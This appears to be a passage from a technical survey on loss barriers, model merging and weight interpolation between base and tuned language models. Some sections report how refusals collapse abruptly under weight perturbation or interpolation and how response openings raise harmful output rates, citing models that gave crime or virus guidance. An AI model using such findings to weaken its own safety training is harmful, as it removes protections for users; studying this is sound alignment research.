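Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a loss barrier remains between two networks even after their neurons are reordered, the networks must rely on different features of the input. They prove this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer. They also point out that two networks that rely on different features can still be linearly connected, so flat loss along the line between a base and a tuned model does not show that both work in the same way.

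They also created a barrier on purpose. During tuning, they raised the loss on images with boxes towards 1 at random points on the line between the tuned and pretrained networks. A second term made the network's internal features similar with and without the box. The resulting network correctly classified 74.1% of photographs without a box and 73.4% of those with a randomly placed box. When the photograph was replaced, its predictions matched the class indicated by the box only 8.75% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. The repair succeeded despite the barrier, so a barrier does not mean that the tuned model is damaged.

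### How long and how freely tuning moves the weights

Most experiments on tuned language models use LoRA because it is cheap. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W_tuned = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank is 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. Training usually starts with one of the thin matrices set to zero, so every copy begins exactly at the base model.

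*Are we Merging the Right Models?* used LoRA at rank 16 to tune Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights into separate experts for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety. Training for each expert continued to five times the number of steps that gave the lowest loss on held-out examples. The barrier, averaged over pairs of experts, was up to 0.35 nats, which corresponds to an increase in perplexity of about 42%. That is substantial but far from a breakdown, although the barrier between a particular pair could have been higher.

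Accuracy fell much more when the researchers averaged all five experts. Simple averages lost 14 to 23 percentage points across the four domains other than safety as training lengthened. In mathematics, the averaged 4-billion-parameter model scored 64.8% when its experts had trained for a quarter of the reference duration, but only 20.3% at five times that duration, compared with 61.6% for the base model. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 25.5% at the reference duration to 6% at five times it.

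TIES, a merging method that discards small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts among the rest, did not have this problem. Its mathematics score peaked at 66.7% and its refusals at 68.5%, both when the experts had trained for three times the reference duration. The collapse thus depended on how the experts were combined. The average of five experts also does not lie on the line between any two of them, so its poor scores do not contradict the moderate barriers.

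The researchers suggest that LoRA's low rank keeps the experts in the pretrained basin. Testing this requires a comparison with full-weight tuning, which they leave to future work. Low rank restricts the directions in which a matrix can change, but not how far. Full-weight tuning can also move in directions that LoRA rules out, and the loss may curve downward more sharply in some of them.

Earlier evidence suggests the opposite. Qin and colleagues compared full-weight tuning of the language model T5 with adapters, small new modules inserted into a frozen network. The adapters had 2.38% as many trainable weights. Fully tuned copies stayed linearly connected after 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 steps, even when the researchers had added different random noise to their starting weights. Performance fell sharply between copies whose adapters had started from different random weights, and longer training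 sometimes made the drop worse. The random starts are a likely reason, since two such adapters have no common starting point. LoRA avoids this problem at the start of training, so the adapter results don't show how it compares with full-weight tuning.

Long full-weight training need not break the connection either. In *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining RoBERTa on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news in turn, for 12,500 steps each. They then tuned the original and its descendants on a task about chemicals and proteins and measured accuracy along the lines between their weights. Accuracy dipped only slightly in the middle, and the dip hardly changed as training on the biomedical papers lengthened. When they replaced the descendants with a RoBERTa model pretrained from scratch, accuracy dropped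 sharply.

The subject matter of the extra training had more effect than its length. The dip between the original model and the one trained on product reviews was deeper than the dip between the original and that same model after it had also been trained on news. Qin and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that the news articles most resembled RoBERTa's original training data.

### Merged models that collapse

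Merging fails for some combinations of tasks, whatever the method. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, tuned Llama, Qwen and T5 models separately on each of eight language tasks, then merged the eight experts from each base model using five methods. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B before merging and after simple averaging.

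| Task | Question put to the model | Expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | Does a sentence follow, given what a pronoun refers to? | 84.5% | 12.7% |
| QQP | Are two questions duplicates? | 88.7% | 62.4% |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 90.4% | 78.2% |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 97.1% | 95.1% |

The other four methods left WNLI accuracy between 11.3% and 19.7%. A larger model did not help, as the averaged 3-billion-parameter model scored 38.0% on WNLI. Across all results, accuracy losses differed significantly between tasks but not between merging methods.

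The researchers found similar failures when they merged LoRA-tuned versions of Mistral-7B in 25 random groups of eight. In about two-thirds of the groups, the merged model scored more than 30% below the expert on at least one task. Only one merged model stayed within 10% of the experts on every task.

To find a predictor of failure, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of their eight Qwen2.5-3B experts. They calculated four measures of conflict between the weight differences, including how often two experts changed a weight in opposite directions. None correlated significantly with the loss of accuracy under any merging method. They also gave the experts the same inputs and measured the distance between their hidden states, the intermediate lists of numbers that a network computes. This distance correlated with the loss of accuracy under four of the five methods, with p-values of 0.001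 to 0.006. The exception was DARE, which discards a random part of each weight difference and gave unstable results.

A plausible reason is that measures of weight conflict treat all changes of the same size alike, whereas hidden states reflect only changes that affect the computation. The evidence is fairly limited. The 28 pairs come from only eight experts, and with so few pairs, a real but moderate correlation could fail to reach significance. WNLI's hidden states were also unusually far from those of most other tasks, so this task may account for much of the result.

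One experiment supports the explanation more firmly. In a group of Mistral experts, the task whose hidden states differed most from the others lost 70.8% of its score after merging with TIES. When the researchers replaced it with more compatible tasks and merged again, the worst losses in the two new groups were 17.8% and 19.1%.

Merging collapse does not necessarily indicate a loss barrier. An average of eight experts contains only an eighth of each expert's weight difference, so an expert's score may fall simply because most of that difference is gone. The merged model's QQP score is consistent with this, since it is close to what a model would get by always answering "not a duplicate". The WNLI score is harder to explain this way, because guessing between two labels would give about 50%.

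Cao and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it assumes that every mixture of the experts has low training loss, so it cannot explain how a barrier arises. It shows that if the hidden states of two experts are a distance D apart, the hidden states of any merged model must be at least D/2 from those of at least one expert. This is true of any model between two others, including one that works well.

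### Models that never shared weights

Two separately pretrained models are the clearest case of a broken connection, and much of the break comes from permutation symmetry. Consider a network that adds the outputs of two hidden neurons, each of which multiplies the input x by a weight and returns the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the weights are 1 and −1, the first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones, so the network outputs the absolute value of x. Swapping the neurons makes the weights −1 and 1 and leaves the output unchanged. Halfway between these two networks, however, both weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every input. If we swap the neurons of one network back before averaging, the two networks are identical and the barrier disappears.

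Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have many more symmetries of this kind. Their attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, can be reordered, as neurons can. Transformers also have continuous symmetries, such as multiplying one weight matrix inside a head by any invertible matrix and the next by its inverse. This leaves the result unchanged, so infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function.

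*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* uses these symmetries to align separately trained models. The researchers first matched neurons and heads with similar weights. They then used gradient descent to adjust the continuous symmetries of both models, to lower the loss at random points on the line between them. Each model still computes the same function as before, and only the models between them change. The table shows perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the barrier in the mean form.

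| Pair of models | Perplexity at the ends | Highest on the line before alignment | Highest after alignment | Barrier before and after (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 71 and 64 | 36,100 | 82 | 6.28 → 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 18 and 18 | 1,760 | 22 | 4.60 → 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 13 and 13 | 558 | 16 | 3.74 → 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 11 and 11 | 36,400 | 52 | 8.10 → 1.53 |

Before alignment, the interpolated models in the middle were useless. After alignment, the Pythia barriers were small, but OLMo-7B's perplexity still rose more than fourfold. The largest Pythia model is about the same size as OLMo-7B, so the researchers suggest that training data, initialisation and the course of training may explain the difference.

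The barriers are low partly because the researchers trained the alignment on WikiText, the same kind of text they used to measure the barrier, so it also adapted the interpolated models to Wikipedia. A tenth of the way along the line between the Pythia-6.9B models, perplexity falls to 9.7, below the 13 at either end. It then climbs to 15.7 in the middle and falls again to 9.8. Measured from these two low points, the hump is about 0.48 nats high, rather than the 0.18 measured from the ends. The convexity gap of Juneja and colleagues detects this kind of hump, which the ordinary barrier understates.

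Removing most of the barrier on one kind of text only partly restored the endpoint models' other abilities. On a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B scored 83.9%, the best aligned model from the middle of the path about 64%, and the unaligned one 35.5%. On easy school science questions, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 37.2% even after the new alignment.

### Which conditions a base model and its tuned version meet

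Tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a base model and its tuned version meet the condition of shared weights as fully as any pair can. The failed connections between separately trained models therefore give little reason to expect a failure here, but their barriers of several nats provide a scale for comparison.

The loss barrier is also likely to be lower between the base and a sibling than between two siblings. If two siblings' weight differences from the base are equal in length and at right angles, the squared distance between the siblings is twice that from either one to the base. For the same limit on downward curvature, the bound on the barrier between them is then twice as high. A barrier between siblings, such as the BERT copies or the Qwen experts, therefore does not imply one between either sibling and the base, and a flat line between siblings does not rule one out.

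Merging collapse applies least to the line between a pretrained model and its aligned version. It occurs when one set of weights must perform the tasks of several expert models, whereas no one expects a model halfway along this line to match the aligned one. The distance between hidden states might still help predict a loss barrier on the line, but Cao and colleagues compared experts only with one another, not with the base model.

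The findings of Lubana and colleagues apply most directly, because they tested the same kind of pair. Their results suggest that loss will stay flat along the line between the two models when tuning is gentle and draws on abilities the base model already has, which probably describes much of instruction tuning. A barrier is more likely when tuning uses a high learning rate or has to teach something that pretraining left out. Developers now often train models at length on reasoning or other specialised skills after pretraining. Some of these models end up many times further from their starting point than an ordinary instruction-tuned model does, so for them a shared checkpoint is weaker evidence of a flat line.

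## The view that a low-loss path can hide abrupt changes in behaviour

On this view, behaviour may change abruptly along the straight line between two models even if the line crosses no loss barrier. A model halfway along the line need not refuse half as often as the tuned model, or follow instructions half as well.

The loss is a poor measure of abrupt changes in behaviour because it averages over every token in a text, whereas behaviour can depend on a few of them. Suppose one token in a thousand determines whether the model refuses a request. If tuning raises that token's probability from 0.001 to 0.999, its loss falls from 6.9 nats to almost zero, but the average loss falls by only 0.007 nats.

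*Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) interpolates between the base and post-trained versions of "student" models, which learn by imitating another model. The loss changed smoothly along the line, both on answers with explicit reasoning and on answers without it. This is good evidence against a sharp barrier, but it doesn't show what the interpolated models would write.

*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* goes further, arguing from linear connectivity that interpolation gives "valid, well-behaved models". Its test for connectivity is more lenient than one based on the chord between the endpoint losses, since the loss only has to stay close to or below that of the worse endpoint. Passing this test makes a complete breakdown unlikely, but a model can predict text well and still behave unlike either endpoint.

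### From steady scores to sudden switches

As noted earlier, the loss never rises above the chord if every token's score, also called its logit, changes at a constant rate along the line. The same assumption determines how the probabilities change. Let the score of token j be

zⱼ(λ) = (1 − λ) zⱼ(base) + λ zⱼ(tuned)

A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so

p_λ(j) = p_base(j)^(1−λ) · p_tuned(j)^λ / C(λ)

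where C(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a geometric mixture of the two models' distributions. An ordinary mixture would add a fraction of one probability to a fraction of the other, whereas a geometric mixture multiplies powers of them. When we compare two tokens a and b, C(λ) cancels:

log [p_λ(a) / p_λ(b)] = (1 − λ) log [p_base(a) / p_base(b)] + λ log [p_tuned(a) / p_tuned(b)]

The log-odds between the two tokens therefore change at a constant rate. Each token's probability is an S-shaped function of the log-odds, so its rate of change varies. The table shows this for a model that must either refuse or comply, and whose probability of refusing is 0.001 before tuning and 0.999 after.

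| λ | Log-odds of refusing | Probability in the geometric mixture | Probability in an ordinary mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | −3.5 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | −1.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

A quarter of the way from the pretrained weights to the tuned ones, the model still complies with 97% of requests. The probability of refusing then rises by 60 percentage points within a fifth of the line. There is no loss barrier to reveal this change. On a text where refusing is correct, the loss falls along the whole line and is 0.69 nats at the midpoint, far below the endpoint average of 3.45.

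The switch is more abrupt when the endpoints disagree more strongly. For the probability to go from 10% to 90%, the log-odds must rise by 4.4, which takes about a third of the line in this example. If the endpoint probabilities were 0.3 and 0.7, the log-odds would rise by only 1.7 and the curve would be almost straight. At λ = 0.25, the probability would be 0.40, the same as in an ordinary mixture.

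Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, turns any such curve into a single jump. Suppose the log-odds of refusing are −6 in the base model and +2 in the tuned one. At position λ they are −6 + 8λ, which is zero at λ = 0.75. With greedy decoding, the model always complies before that point and always refuses after it. If we instead sample tokens according to their probabilities, it refuses 12% of the time at λ = 0.5, 50% at λ = 0.75 and 88% at the tuned end.

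With more than two options, a model partway along the path can also do something that neither endpoint usually does. Suppose the base model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and the tuned model gives token B the same. Each gives the other's most likely token a probability of 0.0001, and both give token C about 0.1. At the midpoint, C has a probability of 0.84, because the tuned model almost rules out A and the base model almost rules out B. A score that depends on choosing A or B would drop sharply there, again without a loss barrier.

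### The link to RLHF

Developers often add a penalty to RLHF that keeps the tuned model close to its starting point. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities over responses from the tuned one. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

where the reference is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, begin with the known solution to this problem. For a request x, the optimal probability of a whole response y with reward r is

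π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is again a normalising constant. Changing the penalty from β to β/λ raises the exponential to the power λ. By the formula above, that exponential equals Z(x) · π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). Substituting this and absorbing the constants gives

π_{β/λ}(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) · π_β(y|x)^λ

The geometric mixture of whole responses at λ is therefore the model that ideal training would have produced with a penalty of β/λ. The penalty is 2β at the midpoint and 4β at λ = 0.25. In this ideal case, we could call the mixture "partly aligned" in a precise sense.

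The result also means that abrupt switches can occur without interpolation. If a developer retrained the model from the start at each penalty strength and reached the optimum every time, the odds between any two responses would follow the same formula, so a gradual change in the penalty would produce the same sudden change in behaviour.

The identity holds only if the tuned model exactly maximises the penalised reward relative to the model at the other end of the line. In most of Liu and colleagues' experiments, that reference model had already undergone supervised tuning. Most assistants also go through supervised tuning, which doesn't maximise a penalised reward, so the identity does not cover the whole line from the base model to the finished assistant. We can always construct a reward for which a given tuned model would be the optimum, but it may not be one that anyone chose.

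Liu and colleagues turned the formula into a practical method, decoding-time realignment. It runs the reference and tuned models side by side, mixes their scores at every token and samples from the result. They compared these mixtures with models they had retrained at the corresponding penalties. In one test, which rewarded a small model for writing summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, the mixtures and the retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths.

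In a more realistic test, another language model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts. Summaries from the mixtures and the retrained models mostly won at similar rates. Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model gave a higher average log-probability to the summary people preferred. The two kinds of model scored similarly on this measure for small λ, but the gap widened as λ grew, particularly beyond 1.

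They also asked a mixture based on the chat model Zephyr-7B how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 it gave instructions. At λ = 1/6 it declined to condone crime but offered a general overview, and at λ = 1 it advised against the idea. By λ = 10 the text was losing coherence. These single responses illustrate the range of behaviour but don't show how often each kind occurs.

### Where the formula fails

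The KL identity applies to whole responses, but decoding-time realignment works one token at a time. Mixing the two models' probabilities for whole responses would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. The results can differ because the token-level method ignores how closely the two models' predictions for the rest of the response match.

Suppose both models choose openings A and B equally often. After A they continue identically, but after B each gives its own continuation a probability of 0.99 and the other model's 0.01. At the midpoint, the token-level mixture starts with B half the time, but the whole-response mixture does so only 17% of the time because no continuation of B is likely under both models. Like the token-level mixture, an interpolated model generates one token at a time, so it would match the retrained model only approximately even if its scores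 changed linearly.

The assumption that scores change linearly with the weights is another approximation. Liu and colleagues tested it indirectly by mixing the weights of the two Zephyr models instead of their scores. If the relationship were exactly linear, the two methods would have given the same model. Mixing the weights worked, but it earned lower marks than mixing the scores on MT-Bench, a set of questions for which GPT-4 graded the answers. Rofin and colleagues found almost no difference in GPT-2 for multiples between 0 and 1, so the size of the error must depend on the models.

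Mixing scores doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) tries to build the same control into a single model. Interpolating weights also avoids this overhead, but the formula then only roughly predicts what the model will do.

There is some evidence that a low-loss path is a reasonable guide to behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the tokens whose log-probabilities changed most also tended to change most steadily. For example, "wait" and "but" became more likely, while "earlier" and "alternatively" became less likely. Large shifts like these are the most likely to flip a behaviour. But the study took its measurements during training, and the path of training need not match the straight line between its endpoints.

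### Reasoning that appears within a fifth of the line

*Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of an abrupt change. It interpolates between two official versions of Qwen3-4B. The Instruct model (λ = 0) answers directly, while the Thinking model (λ = 1) first writes out its reasoning and closes it with a special marker. Both are tuned models, and by the paper's similarity measure they are about half as far from each other as either is from the base model.

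The table shows results on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Accuracy is the average over 64 responses to each AIME problem and eight to each IFEval prompt.

| λ | AIME accuracy | IFEval accuracy | IFEval response length (tokens) | IFEval responses with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6% | 83.5% | 1,174 | 0% |
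| 0.2 | 52.2% | 79.7% | 4,933 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 70.2% | 6,492 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 68.8% | 2,932 | 69.9% |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 85.9% | 1,445 | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 86.9% | 1,556 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 80.4% | 86.6% | 2,091 | 100% |

Wu and colleagues divide the line into three stages. Below λ = 0.4, responses grow longer but almost never contain the marker. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the share of responses containing it jumps from almost none to almost all. Above 0.6, AIME responses keep getting longer, while accuracy improves more slowly and then levels off. Qwen3-30B-A3B and a pair of Llama-3.1-8B models showed the same pattern, with the middle stage running from 0.5 to 0.8 for Qwen and from 0.4 to 0.8 for Llama.

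On IFEval, the share of responses with the marker changes much as the formula predicts. Its log-odds are −4.1, 0.8 and 5.5 at λ = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so they rise in nearly equal steps. At that rate they would rise by about 48 from λ = 0 to λ = 1, compared with 14 in the refusal example, so the switch happens over a much smaller range of λ. The steps on AIME are less even, at 4.6 and then at least 7. Three points averaged over many prompts can't establish that the log-odds rise linearly with λ.

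AIME accuracy rose much more gradually than the use of the marker. At λ = 0.4, the model already solved 90% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, the same share as the Thinking model. Raising λ further mostly made correct answers more reliable.

IFEval accuracy falls well below both endpoints in the middle of the path. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to longer responses breaking the length limits set in some prompts. That explanation fits the first stage, but from λ = 0.4 to 0.5 the average length fell by more than half and accuracy still fell further. In the 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy was lowest at λ = 0.6, at 78.8%, although responses there were only slightly longer than those of the Thinking model, which scored 87.2%. Sampling settings do not explain the drop either, since changing them moved the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at λ = 0.4 by less than two points.

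One of the paper's examples suggests another cause. A prompt asked the model to reply with one of three phrases and nothing else. At λ = 0.4, the model reasoned at length, much as the Thinking model did, but then wrote a tool-call marker instead of the usual one before its answer. A grader that removes only the reasoning before the usual marker would treat the whole output as the answer. The wrong marker also resembles token C in the earlier example, which wins in the middle of the path although neither endpoint favours it.

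If such cases are common, the jump in the marker's frequency overstates how suddenly reasoning itself appears. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, responses at λ = 0.4 were already ten times as long as the Instruct model's. Accuracy had risen from 41.3% to 61.3%, although only 4% of responses contained the marker.

Wu and colleagues also tested a mixture of the Thinking model and the base model, with four-fifths of the weight on the Thinking model. The mixture used the marker in nearly every response and scored 85.0% on IFEval, but its AIME accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 80.5% when the Instruct model replaced the base model. Testing one mixture cannot show where behaviour switches on the line between the base and Thinking models. The paper does not report loss values, so it demonstrates an abrupt change in behaviour but does not establish that the path has no barrier.

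### How much the opening decides

A behaviour can switch suddenly if a few early tokens determine the rest of the response. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, using Olmo-3-7B and a version trained directly from it by reinforcement learning (RL). One model wrote the opening of each response, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and then either the same model or the other continued. The table shows accuracy on 500 mathematics problems.

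| Model that wrote the opening | Model that wrote the rest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | RL | 43.7% |
| RL | RL | 75.1% |
| RL | Base | 77.7% |

The opening of the response accounts for essentially the whole gap. The RL model wrote "Okay" after the first blank line in 99% of its responses. The same word opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the last part of the base model's training data, so it leads the base model into similar reasoning text. When the researchers gave both models the same preceding text, their predictions differed most at the first two tokens and were similar afterwards.

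In the researchers' own training run, RL raised the probability of opening with a blank line and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. If we treat this opening as a single choice whose log-odds change linearly with λ, its probability would be 0.35 at the midpoint of the path and would pass one half at about λ = 0.75. Average accuracy would then rise fairly gradually under random sampling but could jump under greedy decoding.

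A further experiment shows that such a change may barely affect the loss. The researchers edited one weight matrix in the base model to make the opening more likely, while limiting the effect on ordinary text. Accuracy rose to about the level reached when they supplied the opening themselves. Perplexity on web text rose from 12.890 to 12.895, a change in loss of about 0.0004 nats.

How a response begins also affects its safety. The researchers gave the base model 200 unsafe requests and fixed the opening of its responses. Of the responses that began with "Okay" and a comma, 42.4% were harmful, compared with 0.2% when a full stop and a blank line came before "Okay". A small shift in probability between two openings could therefore change how safe a model is.

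These results come from RL applied directly to base models, and longer training pipelines may add abilities that no opening can bring out. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. They did not interpolate between the models, so the experiment supplies a mechanism for abrupt changes along the line but does not show that they occur.

### Refusals between a base model and its chat version

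In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested refusals on the line from a base model, Llama-2-7B, to its aligned chat version. They gave models along the line 80 harmful requests and looked for refusal phrases in the responses. With the chat model's prompt format, safety stayed at the chat model's level for some distance towards the base model.

The base model's end of the curve is harder to interpret. The base model often repeated the safety instructions in the prompt, and the test counted this as refusing. This made the model appear safer than it was, so it is difficult to tell where real refusals begin.

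Peng and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they shifted chat models' weights in random directions. Safety held at first and then dropped abruptly, while scores on three knowledge and mathematics tests changed gradually. The pattern was the same with a separate safety classifier, so it was not an artefact of measuring safety by refusal phrases. The text also stayed fluent well after refusals had failed. In one example, a perturbed Llama 2 chat model solved a simple sum correctly and also gave guidelines for creating and distributing viruses.

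Results along random directions are little guide to what happens along the direction of tuning, and pass/fail scores can make a gradual change look abrupt. The experiment still shows that fluency and refusals can fail at different distances from the same model, so a low loss is weak evidence that safety training is intact.

### Gradual control of style

In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025) found much more orderly behaviour. For each of five attributes (sentiment, politeness, formality, simplicity and humour), they used LoRA to tune two Llama-2-7B models towards opposite extremes. They then interpolated between the two models, generated three continuations for each of 1,000 story prompts and scored the text with a classifier.

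Every attribute changed smoothly and predictably. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose in a nearly straight line, while sentiment and humour levelled off towards the ends. Average perplexity on Wikipedia text was 4.95. When λ was below about −1 or above about 2, perplexity rose sharply and the scores became erratic.

The researchers also tuned models on mixtures of the two extremes, such as a quarter formal and three-quarters informal text. The interpolated models' scores differed from those of the corresponding tuned models by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that combined the models' token scores instead of their weights had an average error of 0.11. Interpolating weights can thus give finer control than combining token scores, even though the latter is closer to the theory.

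These results are compatible with the log-odds formula. Style usually depends on many word choices, and the endpoints may differ only mildly on each, in which case the formula gives an almost straight line. An S-shaped curve would produce the levelling off in sentiment and humour. Refusing a request or starting to reason depends more on a few choices where the endpoints disagree strongly. Both endpoints were style-tuned models, so the experiment does not test the line from a base model to an assistant.

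Averaging over prompts can also hide abrupt changes. Suppose a model switches from complying to refusing at a different λ for each request, and these switching points are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. The refusal rate would then rise in a straight line across that range, even though the response to each request changed all at once.

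## Measured paths from base to instruction-tuned models

Several groups have tested models whose weights lie on the line between a model before alignment training and the same model after it. Most hoped to recover abilities that tuning had damaged and were not looking for barriers. None found a breakdown between a base model and its ordinary instruction-tuned version, although abilities changed at different rates along the line. The only poor results came from models that had further training of other kinds.

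### Averaging models before and after RLHF

In an early experiment, described in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. They then applied RLHF in rounds. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the model trained on the best ones. As the reward rose, the model became worse at reading comprehension and at translating from French. Its scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities the alignment tax.

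Lin and colleagues interpolated between a model's weights from before and after RLHF. They compared this with stopping training early, penalising distance from the starting weights, using LoRA, and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs. Every method lost some reward in preserving the model's abilities, but interpolation offered a better trade-off than nearly all the others. It also beat mixing pretraining text into training on two of three benchmarks, even when the mix contained up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Results were similar for Mistral-7B.

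A large barrier would have lowered both the reward and the benchmark scores in the middle of the line, so these trade-off curves are evidence against one. When the researchers averaged only the layers nearest the input, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They explain this with a simplified classifier in which each model relies on a set of features that sometimes fail. An averaged model can use both models' features, which helps if the two tasks share features. They then let the averaging ratio differ between parts of the network, which improved the trade-off further.

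Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) made interpolation back to the starting model part of a training method, *WARP*. They trained two copies of a supervised-tuned Gemma 7B with reinforcement learning, merged them, and interpolated between the merged model and the starting one at λ = 0 (the starting model), 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 (the merged model). Moving back towards the starting model reduced the KL divergence proportionally more than the reward.

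The geometric mixture from the previous section would behave in the same way. If Var(r) is the variance of the reward among the mixture's responses and stays constant along the path, then

reward gain = λ Var(r) / β

KL divergence = λ² Var(r) / (2β²)

At λ = 0.3, the mixture keeps 30% of the reward gain with only 9% of the KL divergence. We should therefore expect a trade-off curve of this shape when the models' scores change steadily.

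More surprisingly, models on the line had higher reward than checkpoints from the two training runs at the same KL divergence. This would be impossible if training were perfect, because the geometric mixture already has the highest possible reward for its KL divergence. The runs must therefore have moved away from the starting model in ways that added little reward. Some of the advantage may also come from merging the two copies, which had already raised the reward before the interpolation.

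In Ramé and colleagues' experiments, interpolated models were sound enough to train further. The researchers started another round of training from the model at λ = 0.3 and repeated the whole procedure five times. In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral, their model improved until the third round and then levelled off. After the third round, it solved 66.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 55.6% for the released Gemma 7B 1.1.

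Both experiments start from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so they cover only the last part of the path from a base model to an assistant. The straight line from the base model to the final model generally does not pass through the supervised checkpoint. Even if there were no loss barrier between the base model and that checkpoint, or between the checkpoint and the final model, there could still be one on the direct line.

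### From the base model to the finished assistant

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) interpolated linearly between the official base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, in steps of 0.1. The models had between 1 and 27 billion weights.

Hu and colleagues used three merging methods. Linear interpolation follows the straight line between the two sets of weights. Spherical interpolation (SLERP) follows an arc, turning steadily from the direction of one set to that of the other. Ramé and colleagues found that the full weights of related models are nearly parallel, in which case the arc and the line almost coincide. DARE-TIES combines DARE and TIES, both described earlier, and discards part of the weight difference, so its models lie off the line. For Llama, Hu and colleagues report only SLERP and DARE-TIES.

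The table shows the results of linear interpolation for Gemma-3-12B. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects, with ten options per question. BBH contains 23 kinds of reasoning problem, and MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems in a set taken from school math competitions.

| λ | MMLU-Pro | BBH | IFEval | MATH Level 5 | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.35% | 54.31% | 19.41% | 16.31% | 0.024 |
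| 0.2 | 43.97% | 57.75% | 26.43% | 26.21% | 0.126 |
| 0.4 | 44.17% | 60.81% | 41.40% | 39.12% | 0.221 |
| 0.5 | 44.04% | 61.66% | 46.40% | 43.28% | 0.266 |
| 0.6 | 43.82% | 62.85% | 49.17% | 47.21% | 0.312 |
| 0.8 | 42.15% | 63.20% | 67.65% | 51.89% | 0.395 |
| 0.9 | 41.36% | 62.49% | 75.05% | 55.89% | 0.431 |
| 1 | 39.82% | 63.27% | 77.08% | 55.82% | 0.533 |

No score collapses between the endpoints. MMLU-Pro accuracy peaks at λ = 0.4, where it is 2.8 percentage points above the chord between the endpoint accuracies. BBH and MATH are also above their chords at the midpoint. IFEval is up to 4.8 points below its chord, but it rises at every step. The other two merging methods, SLERP and DARE-TIES, give similar results, with MMLU-Pro accuracies of 44.1% and 43.3% at λ = 0.5.

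The next table compares the model pairs for which Hu and colleagues published full results. All pairs use linear interpolation except Llama, which uses SLERP. The last two columns give the share of the total change from base to tuned model reached by λ = 0.5.

| Pair | MMLU-Pro, base | Highest in between | MMLU-Pro, tuned | MATH change by midpoint | IFEval change by midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
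| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 30.7% (λ = 0.4) | 29.8% | 47% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 44.2% (λ = 0.4) | 39.8% | 68% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 51.6% (λ = 0.5) | 47.8% | 72% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 29.3% (λ = 0.8) | 28.1% | 14% | −15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 37.7% (λ = 0.9) | 32.8% | 21% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 45.8% (λ = 0.7) | 43.1% | 24% | 49% |
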